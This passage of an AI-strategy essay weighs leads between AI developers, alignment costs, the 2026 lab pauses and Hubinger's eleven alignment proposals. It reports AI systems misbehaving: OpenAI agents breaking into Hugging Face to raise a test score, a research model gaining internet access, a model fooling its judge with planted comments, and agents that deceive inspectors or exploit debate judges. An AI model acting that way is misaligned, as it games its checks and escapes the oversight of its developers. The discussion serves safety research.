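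Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but concludes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that no single laboratory should attempt a strong one. Other laboratories would fear that this laboratory might destroy the world by mistake, and would hurry to get ahead of it. The plan could therefore shorten the lead it depends on.

Critch suggests that several states and companies could each carry out part of the change. For example, they might make the internet much more secure and install devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. His criticism seems fair, but it doesn't answer Critch's point about frightening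 other laboratories.

A commenter on the post *pivotal acts means something specific* objects to the term "pivotal act" because it encourages people to look for heroic actions, which is mostly not how people make complex systems safer.

Dai also doubted that shutting down rivals would make the world much safer. A commenter had argued that it would, even if alignment took decades more. Dai replied that many people and governments would want to seize the AI, and that the unilateral act would have badly destabilised international politics. The commenter conceded that such an act might not improve the chances enough to count as pivotal.

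This is a bigger problem for a tool than for a sovereign. A sovereign stays in control, while a tool stops and waits, so its users have to prevent the rivals from rebuilding. They may need the tool repeatedly, which prolongs the temptation to misuse it.

### What would make a decisive threshold more likely

A decisive threshold is most plausible if AI improves itself very quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of only months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The leader might then be able to disable a rival's nuclear retaliation through cyberattacks, or automate key industries and produce far more than anyone else.

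Rendall and colleagues add that AI might find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or provide an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

Whether rivals can catch up with the leader depends on what drives AI progress. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, if more data and computing power bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. But if each AI finds better algorithms for training the next, the leader may pull away, unless those gains diminish too.

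Rivals can also steal a model, or train their own on its answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at the second or third of five levels of security, and that reaching the fourth or fifth would probably take more than a few months. A desperate government might sabotage or bomb a data centre. Manufacturing could be another obstacle, because if military strength depends on having many drones and other weapons, even a brilliant AI has to wait for factories to build them. In the second condition, theft reduces L and slow manufacturing increases u.

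Even very rapid improvement in AI might not give any person or government decisive control, because they would have to remain in charge of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very fast progress makes it less likely that anyone will. So the conditions that most favour a system reaching a decisive threshold also leave the least time to align it.

An advantage might also build up through the economy. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing advantages. A companion essay with the same title argues that a country could gain a decisive advantage without an intelligence explosion or the best models, by using AI and building infrastructure more effectively than others. In that case, being first with an aligned system wouldn't be enough if the system was too expensive to use widely.

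Belief in a decisive threshold can be dangerous even if no such threshold exists. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that racing could cause a war between great powers. Rendall and colleagues see reasons why governments might hold back, including nuclear deterrence and a tendency to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

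Doubt about the threshold could make cooperation easier. In an illustration by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two countries get 3 points each if both hold back, while a country that races alone gets 4. If decisive control is less likely than it seemed, racing alone may earn only 3, so a country would gain nothing by racing while its rival holds back.

### The example system in a contest for control

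The example system could be a pivotal tool but not a sovereign, because it waits for human approval before every consequential action.

The aligned system's three-month delay is close to the 100 days in Kokotajlo's example. If its developer started even with the unaligned rival, the developer would lose in a FOOM scenario. With a nine-month lead, the developer would still have six months after the delay to carry out the decisive act.

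The doubled compute matters only if chips are scarce. Suppose an unaligned system would need four months of research to produce a successor that reaches the threshold. With the same chips, the example system would research half as fast and need eight months. It also starts three months late, so alignment delays it by seven months in total. A nine-month lead would leave two months for the decisive act, but a six-month lead would be too short.

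If the decisive act involved 10,000 consequential steps, a hundred reviewers could approve them in just over one working day, but they might not understand what they were approving. Rejecting every step they couldn't follow might put the system below Yudkowsky's performance floor, while reviews that let such steps through would offer little protection. Human approval is therefore practical here mainly if Christiano is right that checking a plan is much easier than devising one.

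## How long real leads are and how far developers hold back

Judging by the models on sale in November 2026, no leading American company was close to nine months ahead of its main rival. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Eight days later, the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

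Release dates are only a rough guide to who is ahead. A company may finish a model months before selling it, or rush a release because a competitor has just released a model. Models with similar scores on an index can also differ in ability. When Epoch's staff graded Astra and Fable 5.2 by hand on tasks from their own work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

Unreleased models can give a company a much longer lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic may well have been months ahead early in the year, but by November the public models were level. Outsiders can't tell how large the gap between unreleased models is now, and the companies may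 not know either.

### China and open models

The gap between countries is longer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch's finding that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch compares release dates, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months and estimates the gap at about nine.

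The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are also Chinese, so they are probably at least seven months behind the best closed ones.

Chinese developers owe part of their progress to American ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It thinks Chinese companies recover half of that lead through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. ChinaTalk suspects they gain even more, because a company that trails by a few months can also read published research, steal secrets, and buy training data after the price has dropped.

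If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. In ChinaTalk's example, American companies hold each new model for an extra six months before release. Chinese developers would then lose about six months of fresh models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that each of the four doublings in a sixteenfold compute advantage adds a little over three months to the lead, so American companies that gave up half of their compute would lose about three months.

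That is good news for anyone who wants the United States to slow down on its own, but it may not last. Chinese companies seem to have copied most in coding, where they are also closest to the American ones. Coding is the skill AI most needs to speed up AI research, so a Chinese company with a good enough coding model might keep improving without much help. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But a customer who uses Claude to write software can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a competitor can train on that information.

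### Turning a higher cost into a delay

Comparing an alignment tax with a lead requires expressing the tax in months. The example system's three-month delay is already in months, but its doubled compute has to be converted.

Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If an aligned system costs k times as much as its rival for the same work, its price will fall to what the rival costs today after this many months:

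lag = 12 × ln k / ln 13

A system that costs twice as much lags by about 3.2 months. Adding the three-month delay puts the example system about 6.2 months behind.

This can be expressed as a difference in ability using time horizons, which are measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, so in 6.2 months they grow by a factor of 2^(6.2/3.6), or about 3.3. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. If the rival had a time horizon of 27 hours, the example system's would be about eight hours.

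These figures assume that both developers spend the same amount. A developer who is willing to pay double is only three months behind, and the rival's time horizon is about 1.8 times as long instead of 3.3 times. The figures also assume that aligned systems get cheaper as quickly as unaligned ones, that the overhead stays at twofold, and that the newest abilities get cheaper as fast as older ones have. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the ratio may be quite different for other work. The figures exclude the time the system waits for people to approve its actions.

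How fast costs fall makes a large difference. Epoch's 13-fold figure measures prices, which can fall for reasons other than better algorithms, such as cheaper chips. Scher and colleagues estimate the gain from algorithms alone at about threefold a year, although their estimate is for training compute. That rate is the better guide if a developer can't buy more chips.

| Cost of the aligned system compared with its rival | Lag if costs fall 13-fold a year | Lag if costs fall threefold a year |
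|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| Twice as much | 3.2 months | 7.6 months |
| Ten times as much | 11 months | 25 months |
| A hundred times as much | 22 months | 50 months |

Greenblatt's Plan C gives the leading company two to nine months for safety. A 6.2-month lag is far too long for a company with two months and leaves a company with nine months 2.8 months to spare. At the slower rate, the example system lags by 10.6 months, which is too long even for a company with nine months.

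### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Companies held back in 2026, usually for a few weeks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It paused again from September 20 to October 1, halting training and testing of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

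The pauses don't seem to have hurt OpenAI much. Less than seven weeks after the September pause ended, Epoch rated OpenAI's best public model about level with Anthropic's. The pauses may not have done much for safety either. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the temporary changes were a good first step, but he wanted a slowdown that outsiders could predict and verify. He also said that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents.

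At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety research without waiting.

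Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because only the company knew when training was supposed to start and it alone will decide when the safety work is good enough. Its October filing for investors had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to the business, and Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably moved the date, since a false statement to investors could have legal consequences. Holding back Mythos for four months looks like a greater sacrifice, if Amodei's account of the lost lead is right.

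### Why six weeks became two or three days

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate comes from a computer model of AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an earlier version, which forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. In the model, better AI speeds up AI research. The estimated effect of a pause is the difference between when AI reaches a milestone with the pause and without it. This depends on many uncertain assumptions, so the project gives the median of a wide range of results.

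The effect is so small mainly because only the training run stops. Researchers keep looking for better methods, with help from their existing models, and can use what they find when training starts in January. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this unused progress an overhang. They warn that a company could catch up very quickly once a limit on training ends, and might return to nearly its original path.

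Because the delay is only six weeks, Anthropic loses very little of its lead, but it also gives the world very little extra time. The delay could still be worthwhile if it is long enough for the company to make its models harder to steal.

Waiting before using a new model for research has a larger effect, because it slows down how each AI helps build the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effects of this and of Anthropic's 14-day wait, assuming the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

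| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 60 days because it applies to each new model. During each wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the total delay.

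In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed wait would not achieve that, since their 126 days are about a third of a year. There may also be little time left to slow down. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it. They changed their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before.

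### Agreements between companies

Many employees of leading AI companies want an agreement on slowing down. In July, 1,224 of them signed a letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

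Governments have been less willing to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that when Amodei proposed slowing down in September, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The White House has since taken a smaller step by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay.

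On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports the accord's first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

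Meeting these deadlines won't slow anyone's research, but the auditors could make a later slowdown easier to check. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer give an auditor a hash of each new version of a model, a short code that identifies its exact weights. The developer would then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps starting at 10 and rising to 90. This would partly answer Tech Trenches' objection, because the auditor would know when the wait began.

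Other limits would be harder to enforce. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but explain how a company could cheat. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to every word containing that letter. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

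### How much time alignment needs

Whether a seven-month lead is long or short depends on how hard alignment is. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, compares three strategies on this basis: countries develop advanced AI cooperatively under common safety rules, one country or alliance tries to get decisively ahead, or everyone stops developing it. It favours cooperation if alignment is fairly easy and there is plenty of time. Trying to get ahead makes more sense if alignment is moderately hard or time is short, particularly if other countries won't cooperate, but it also creates the most danger of its own. If alignment is very hard or impossible, a moratorium may be necessary.

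The race story belongs to the middle case, but one company alone probably doesn't have enough time now. If it paused for three months, a rival that had released its public model within days of the company's own would overtake it, unless the company had a much better unreleased model. American companies acting together would have seven to nine months before China caught up, and longer if Chinese progress also slowed. That is close to the nine-month delay that Yudkowsky's estimate implies for an 18-month project. The race story therefore looks much more realistic if the US government or an agreement between American companies holds them all back, as in Greenblatt's Plan B.

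Lifland considers even this far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so the United States needs a deal with China. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and leaves enough time for reasonable precautions. Both can be right, because reasonable precautions might take months while learning to align superintelligence takes years.

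If alignment does take years, only a coordinated slowdown leaves enough time. Under a working agreement, even a tenfold tax and its 11-month lag would be tolerable, as they are in *AI 2040*'s Plan A. But no such agreement exists, and when companies held back in 2026, they did so voluntarily and briefly. Convergence Analysis's researchers also warn that a half-successful moratorium would be the worst outcome if alignment is feasible, because careful developers would lose the chance to build defences against careless ones. They acknowledge that their comparison treats the difficulty of alignment as known, and they think that accounting for the uncertainty would make a moratorium look better, since a mistake could be catastrophic.

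The story in which one system gains decisive control needs a longer lead than any developer is known to have. Automated AI research might create such a lead, but there was no clear sign in November that it had. METR thought that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, but OpenAI's public model was still about level with Anthropic's.

For a contender, the open models matter most. The example system is 6.2 months behind the best unaligned system at the same price, and open models are at least seven months behind the best closed ones. Its developer would therefore be selling something only slightly better than what anyone can download for free and strip of its safeguards. Falling prices don't help, because the unaligned rival gets cheaper too and the example system still costs twice as much as its rival each year. Paul Christiano's target of a 10% overhead amounts to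 a lag of about two weeks, not much longer than the eight days between the release of Fable 5.2 and Epoch's report that OpenAI had caught up.

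## Eleven alignment proposals compared on competitiveness

When leads are short, developers need to know which alignment methods they can use without falling behind. The fullest comparison on this basis is Hubinger's May 2020 paper, which covers eleven proposals. For each one, Hubinger asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the AI without losing that lead, and whether the finished AI would do the work people want from advanced AI. Hubinger also assesses safety by asking whether people would like the result if the AI pursued its training objective perfectly, and whether it would in fact pursue that objective.

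Hubinger usually states what would have to be true for a method to keep up, without putting figures on cost or delay. He also warns that these are his own versions of the proposals, which their inventors might not endorse. All eleven are ways of building advanced AI with machine learning, so the paper leaves out other routes to safety, such as a worldwide agreement not to build it.

### Rewarding good behaviour and inspecting the result

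In the first proposal, which uses reinforcement learning, developers train several agents in an environment that rewards cooperation, honesty and following human instructions. They then examine the trained agent with transparency tools, which show what is going on inside a model, and start again if they find signs of deception.

This kind of training can be expensive because the agent needs many attempts, especially if some of them take place in the real world. An environment rich enough to teach honesty may also be harder to simulate, which would make safe training cost more. But if nobody can build powerful AI without reinforcement learning, rivals will have most of the same costs. Performance depends on whether one environment can teach everything people want from the AI, from making good decisions to controlling a robot's fingers.

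Of the eleven proposals, this one is probably closest to what an unaligned rival would do anyway, so its alignment tax could be small. But it may not provide much safety. Hubinger thinks inspecting a finished agent is unlikely to expose it if it is actively trying to deceive its inspectors.

### Amplification and reward modelling

In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the answers. The improved model then helps the person answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In the limit, this process would produce a model that imitates an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Paul Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

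Hubinger considers two variants with different safety checks. In one, a person periodically uses an earlier version of the model to inspect the current version. In the other, called relaxed adversarial training, the overseer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is part of the training signal, so the model learns to pass the inspection. The second variant could take far more of the overseer's time, but its model is also more likely to pass. However, the model might learn to pass without becoming safe. Either variant could become uncompetitive if no capable model is transparent enough to pass.

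Hubinger expects imitation to be an efficient way to train AI for work that consists mainly of thinking, but not for fine motor control. Training need not require an overwhelming amount of human labour, because the model can replace the person some of the time, for instance when it is confident of the answer. Performance depends on whether people can always break a hard problem into easier ones. If a discovery requires an insight that no group of people could reach by dividing up the work, an AI that imitates such a group won't make the discovery either.

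Approval-based amplification rewards the model for answers that a person, again with a model's help, approves of. People can often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have had themselves, so this method might produce more capable AI than imitation does. It might also produce an AI that is good at making bad ideas sound convincing. Developers will soon notice if those ideas fail immediately, but if they take years to fail, the method will look more competitive than it is. That would be particularly dangerous if the AI were used for a decisive act, because the act couldn't be repeated.

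Recursive reward modelling adds a second model that learns to predict people's ratings. Developers train an agent to earn high predicted ratings, and the agent then helps people rate a more capable successor. People only have to judge the work, which is easier than demonstrating how to do it. The method can also reward the outcome of a long series of actions, so the agent can learn plans whose benefits come late.

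That ability helps performance but makes the safety check harder. Hubinger prefers to check that a model is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only its present answer, regardless of what happens afterwards. A myopic model has no reason to deceive people now for the sake of a later goal. An agent trained for long-term results is much harder to keep myopic, so developers may have to choose between a more competitive AI and one they can check. The models in the chain might also have different goals and compete for control of the final result, which would make the system less safe and less useful.

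### Debate

In Hubinger's version of debate, two copies of a model argue before a human judge. Each can question earlier versions of the other and examine the other's internals for signs of deception. Training by playing against a copy has produced excellent players of Go and of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, so there is reason for optimism about efficiency.

In those games, however, a computer can tell immediately who has won, whereas a debate needs a person to decide. At five minutes a debate, a hundred judges would need more than 100 working days to judge a million debates. Hubinger suggests training a model to predict the judges' decisions, but warns that this could create further problems for safety and competitiveness.

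Debate should be much cheaper to use than to train. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, Hubinger points out that developers wouldn't have to run a whole debate for every question. If training has worked, they can ask only the first debater, which will give the answer it could best defend. Low running costs would help a contender, but debaters only answer questions, and Hubinger isn't sure that would be enough in a very competitive market.

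Experiments have since tested replacing the human judge with an AI. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model to solve mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution, a second copy argued that it was wrong, and a smaller, weaker model decided whether to accept it. In a comparison run without the second copy, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own.

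The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A third model, rewarded for matching known correct answers, reached 77.3%. The two-point gain is modest, but the model trained with debate also stayed near its peak as training continued, while the one trained without it got worse. That stability is valuable on tasks where developers can't check the answers and so can't tell when to stop training.

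An AI judge removes the bottleneck that worried Hubinger, but debate still has a development tax. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three-quarters to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch of examples taught the model to solve problems, so training took longer. They also had to limit the length of the critic's arguments, because otherwise the critic won almost every time by impressing the judge with long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

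A weaker judge made cheating easier, but adding a round in which the first copy answered its critic largely offset this. So developers may be able to use a cheaper judge if they spend some of the savings on longer debates.

Replacing human judges with AI can also change whether a debate helps the judge at all. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about scientific and technical developments that few of the judges knew well. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer instead, accuracy didn't improve.

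The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. Both were still far more accurate than the people, whose 57.6% was only a little better than guessing between two answers. The experiment had deliberately included many people who started with the wrong belief. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised their accuracy to 65.3% but multiplied the labour. A developer that switches to AI judges therefore saves a lot of time but does not know in advance whether debate will make them more accurate.

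### What the complexity proofs show

Hubinger's argument for debate's performance comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how quickly the effort of solving them grows with their size. Problems in the class P are manageable because the time needed to solve them grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. Problems in NP may be hard to solve, but anyone given a solution can check it in manageable time. For problems in NEXP, even checking a solution may take exponentially growing time.

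The 2020 paper cites a proof that debate with cross-examination can reach NEXP, but lists only NP for approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling. This suggested that debate might be far more capable. Hubinger narrowed the gap within two months. His *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* and its sequel, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), give the following list.

| Method | Hardest class it has been proved to reach | Problems in that class |
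|---|---|---|
| Imitating one person | P | Solvable in a manageable time |
| Debate without cross-examination | PSPACE | Solvable with a manageable amount of memory |
| Imitative amplification, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Checkable in exponential time |
| Imitative amplification with pointers | R | Solvable by a computer with unlimited time |

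Imitative amplification moves ahead of debate when people can use pointers, which let them refer to texts that are too long to read. The proofs give only a lower bound on what each method can reach, so a later proof could change the order again.

The proof for amplification shows how people could together solve problems far too hard for any one of them. Suppose a calculation takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. To find the result of one step, a person needs only a few facts about the previous step, such as the symbol the computer was reading and the symbols on either side of it. The person gets these facts from the model, which imitates another person who would ask about the step before that. Each person does very little work, since even the number of the last step has only 31 digits. But the full chain would involve more than 10³⁰ people, and the model has to imitate the chain's outcome without running it.

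So the proofs assume a model that has learned to do this perfectly. They show that a person who knew the model was perfect would have reason to trust its answers, but might have no way to check them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, had already noted that debate without cross-examination reaches only NP instead of PSPACE if a person must be able to verify the answer.

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P in a reasonable time. If so, nobody can build the perfect models in the proofs, and safety arguments about them don't cover the models people do build. Another commenter replied that the classes are best treated as an analogy, and that it is still useful to know what a method would do if training worked perfectly. The second commenter added that the classes fit human abilities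 badly, since people can solve small examples of some problems thought to lie outside P but can't multiply a trillion numbers by hand, a problem in P.

Hubinger himself accepts that the difference between NP and NEXP may be very small in practice. For a developer choosing a method, this objection seems decisive, because competitiveness depends on how well a model performs after an affordable amount of training, which the proofs don't address. Kenton and colleagues' experiment is more useful because it shows debate 2.6 points behind training on known answers and about two points ahead of training on a judge's opinion alone.

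### Combining amplification with reinforcement learning

Two of Hubinger's proposals are meant to combine the efficiency of reinforcement learning with amplification's human basis. In the first, a model learns to imitate a person it is assisting and also earns rewards when its advice helps that person succeed at a task. The rewards can teach it long-term plans that imitation alone might miss, but developers have to pay for the task's environment.

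Developers can change the balance between the two goals during training. If they finish with imitation, the AI has roughly the abilities and limits of the tree of people. If they keep some weight on the rewards, the AI may become more capable, or it may become worse at working with people.

The second hybrid trains two models. One is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with few restrictions on how it learns. The other answers questions and has to explain the agent so well that a person could predict and reproduce its behaviour. The developers then discard the agent and keep the model that explains it.

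This approach helps competitiveness because the agent can learn by almost the same methods as an unaligned rival. However, the developers have to train two models and hope the explainer can keep up. If each model cost as much as the rival's single model, the developers would spend twice as much, which would put them roughly three to eight months behind at recent rates of progress. The agent is also dangerous until the developers discard it, since it might break out of its test environment or try to influence the explainer.

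### Microscope AI and the speed of human decisions

The remaining three proposals limit what the AI can do in the hope of making it safer. In microscope AI, an idea of the researcher Chris Olah, developers train a model only to predict data, instead of building an agent, and use transparency tools to confirm that it isn't pursuing goals. People then study the model's internals to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to make better decisions themselves.

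Hubinger considers the training competitive because developers already knew in 2020 how to build good predictors. It was less clear how much effort people would need to extract the knowledge. The greatest doubt is about performance, because the AI can contribute only through what people learn from it.

Microscope AI, in which a person studies a model and then makes the decision, may be acceptable for a small number of important decisions. A chief executive who understands the market better can choose a better strategy, and people may prefer to negotiate with a human. But a factory that has to adjust its machines every second can't wait for someone to study a model. Cost rules out many slower tasks too. If an expert needs an hour and charges $100 to reach a decision with microscope AI, the fee is trivial for a $10 million investment but more than blocking a suspicious $50 payment could save.

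The example system has a milder form of the same handicap because its human reviewers only have to approve or reject what it proposes, while users of microscope AI have to work out what to do.

Microscope AI does better as an aid to building other AI. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger says people could use it to learn how AI systems work and how training shapes them, then apply this to the next system. In the race story, that could help a team with a lead, but the team would learn only as fast as its researchers could. The team would gain less than Jan Leike hopes to gain from AI that does the research itself.

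### STEM AI and narrow reward modelling

STEM AI works only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers keep information about people out of its training and use transparency tools to check that it never considers anything beyond these problems. An AI that knows little about people should find it much harder to trick them.

Such a system couldn't run a company or look after customers, so it would leave many economic niches unfilled. Hubinger still thinks it could be enormously valuable. A cure for a major disease might be worth more than anything a general AI produced, and a breakthrough in a field such as nanotechnology might give the system's owners a decisive strategic advantage. They could then spend heavily on aligning a more general AI.

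STEM AI is the only one of the eleven that can't help with alignment research. Its safety depends on not thinking about people, and aligning AI with people requires thinking about them. It could therefore make matters worse by advancing the technology for building powerful AI without improving our understanding of how to make it safe. Hubinger suggests using it to develop technologies that might help indirectly, such as brain uploads, but doubts that would be enough.

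STEM AI suits only some versions of a success story. It could be very useful during the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, but it couldn't do the alignment research that *AI 2040*'s Plan A expects of AI. If its owners gained a decisive advantage, they would still need to prevent others from using the new technology to build unaligned AI until the owners had learned to align a general system themselves.

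Narrow reward modelling trains an agent on human feedback for a single kind of task. The agent stops when it meets a situation too different from its training. Feedback is easier to collect than demonstrations, which helps with the cost of training. How competitive the method's performance is depends on whether people need general AI or could manage with many specialised systems. The agent also loses time when changing conditions make it stop, so the method suits stable tasks better than unpredictable ones.

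### Which stories could use the proposals

The following entries are inferences from Hubinger's verdicts, on the assumption that each method makes AI safe. Hubinger doesn't sort the proposals by success story himself.

| Proposal | Slowdown | Race | Contender | Decisive system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | Yes | Yes, if inspection is quick | Yes, if the safer environment costs little extra | Yes, if training fits within the lead |
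| Imitative amplification, both versions | Yes | Yes, for research | For work that consists mainly of thinking | Yes, if imitating people is enough to reach the threshold |
| Approval-based amplification | Yes | Yes, for research | Yes, if approved ideas also work in practice | Only if people can recognise a bad plan |
| Recursive reward modelling | Yes | Yes | Yes, including long projects | Yes, if people can oversee long-term plans |
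| Debate | Yes | Yes, with AI judges | For answering questions | As an adviser |
| The two hybrids | Yes | With a long enough lead | Yes, if the extra training is a one-time cost | With a long enough lead |
| Microscope AI | Yes | Only as fast as researchers can learn from it | For a few large decisions | If people can act on what they learn |
| STEM AI | For technology, but not for alignment research | No | For scientific work | Possibly |
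| Narrow reward modelling | For approved uses | For separate research tasks | In stable niches | If one narrow ability is enough |

Almost all of the proposals are usable in a slowdown, because developers can choose expensive or slow methods without losing to a rival. Hubinger's tests are too strict for this story. A method that would use up any developer's entire lead fails the test of training competitiveness, but it could still be a good choice for a ten-year pause.

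The training test fits the race story and the contest for decisive control, since it concerns a team that could lose its lead. Even in these cases, the result depends on what counts as a reasonable lead. American companies' public models are roughly equal in capability, so hardly any method that causes a delay would pass if one company used it alone, though such a method might pass if all the companies waited together.

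By contrast, the performance test is written for a world like the contender's, in which AI has many economic niches to fill. A research assistant has to fill only one, and a pivotal tool needs only the abilities its decisive act requires. One reader of the paper proposed a separate criterion called "taking-over-the-world competitiveness" and rated narrow reward modelling high on it. The term is half a joke, but it covers a case that Hubinger's two tests leave out, in which a system could fail in most markets and still win a decisive contest.

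Neither test fully accounts for the time researchers need before training can begin. Hubinger has said in discussion that all eleven proposals need at least some ability to understand a model's internals. If the necessary tools don't exist yet, a method could look competitive and still arrive years too late. Commenting on his own ratings, Daniel Kokotajlo said that the problem of making sure an AI really pursues its training objective could delay nearly every alignment method. Such a delay hardly affects how the eleven proposals rank against each other, but it puts all of them further behind a rival that doesn't wait.

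### One criterion or two

Some readers questioned whether training and performance competitiveness are different. One argued that developers can always improve an AI by spending more on training. If so, a method that makes training expensive and a method that produces weak AI have the same fault of giving less performance for the money.

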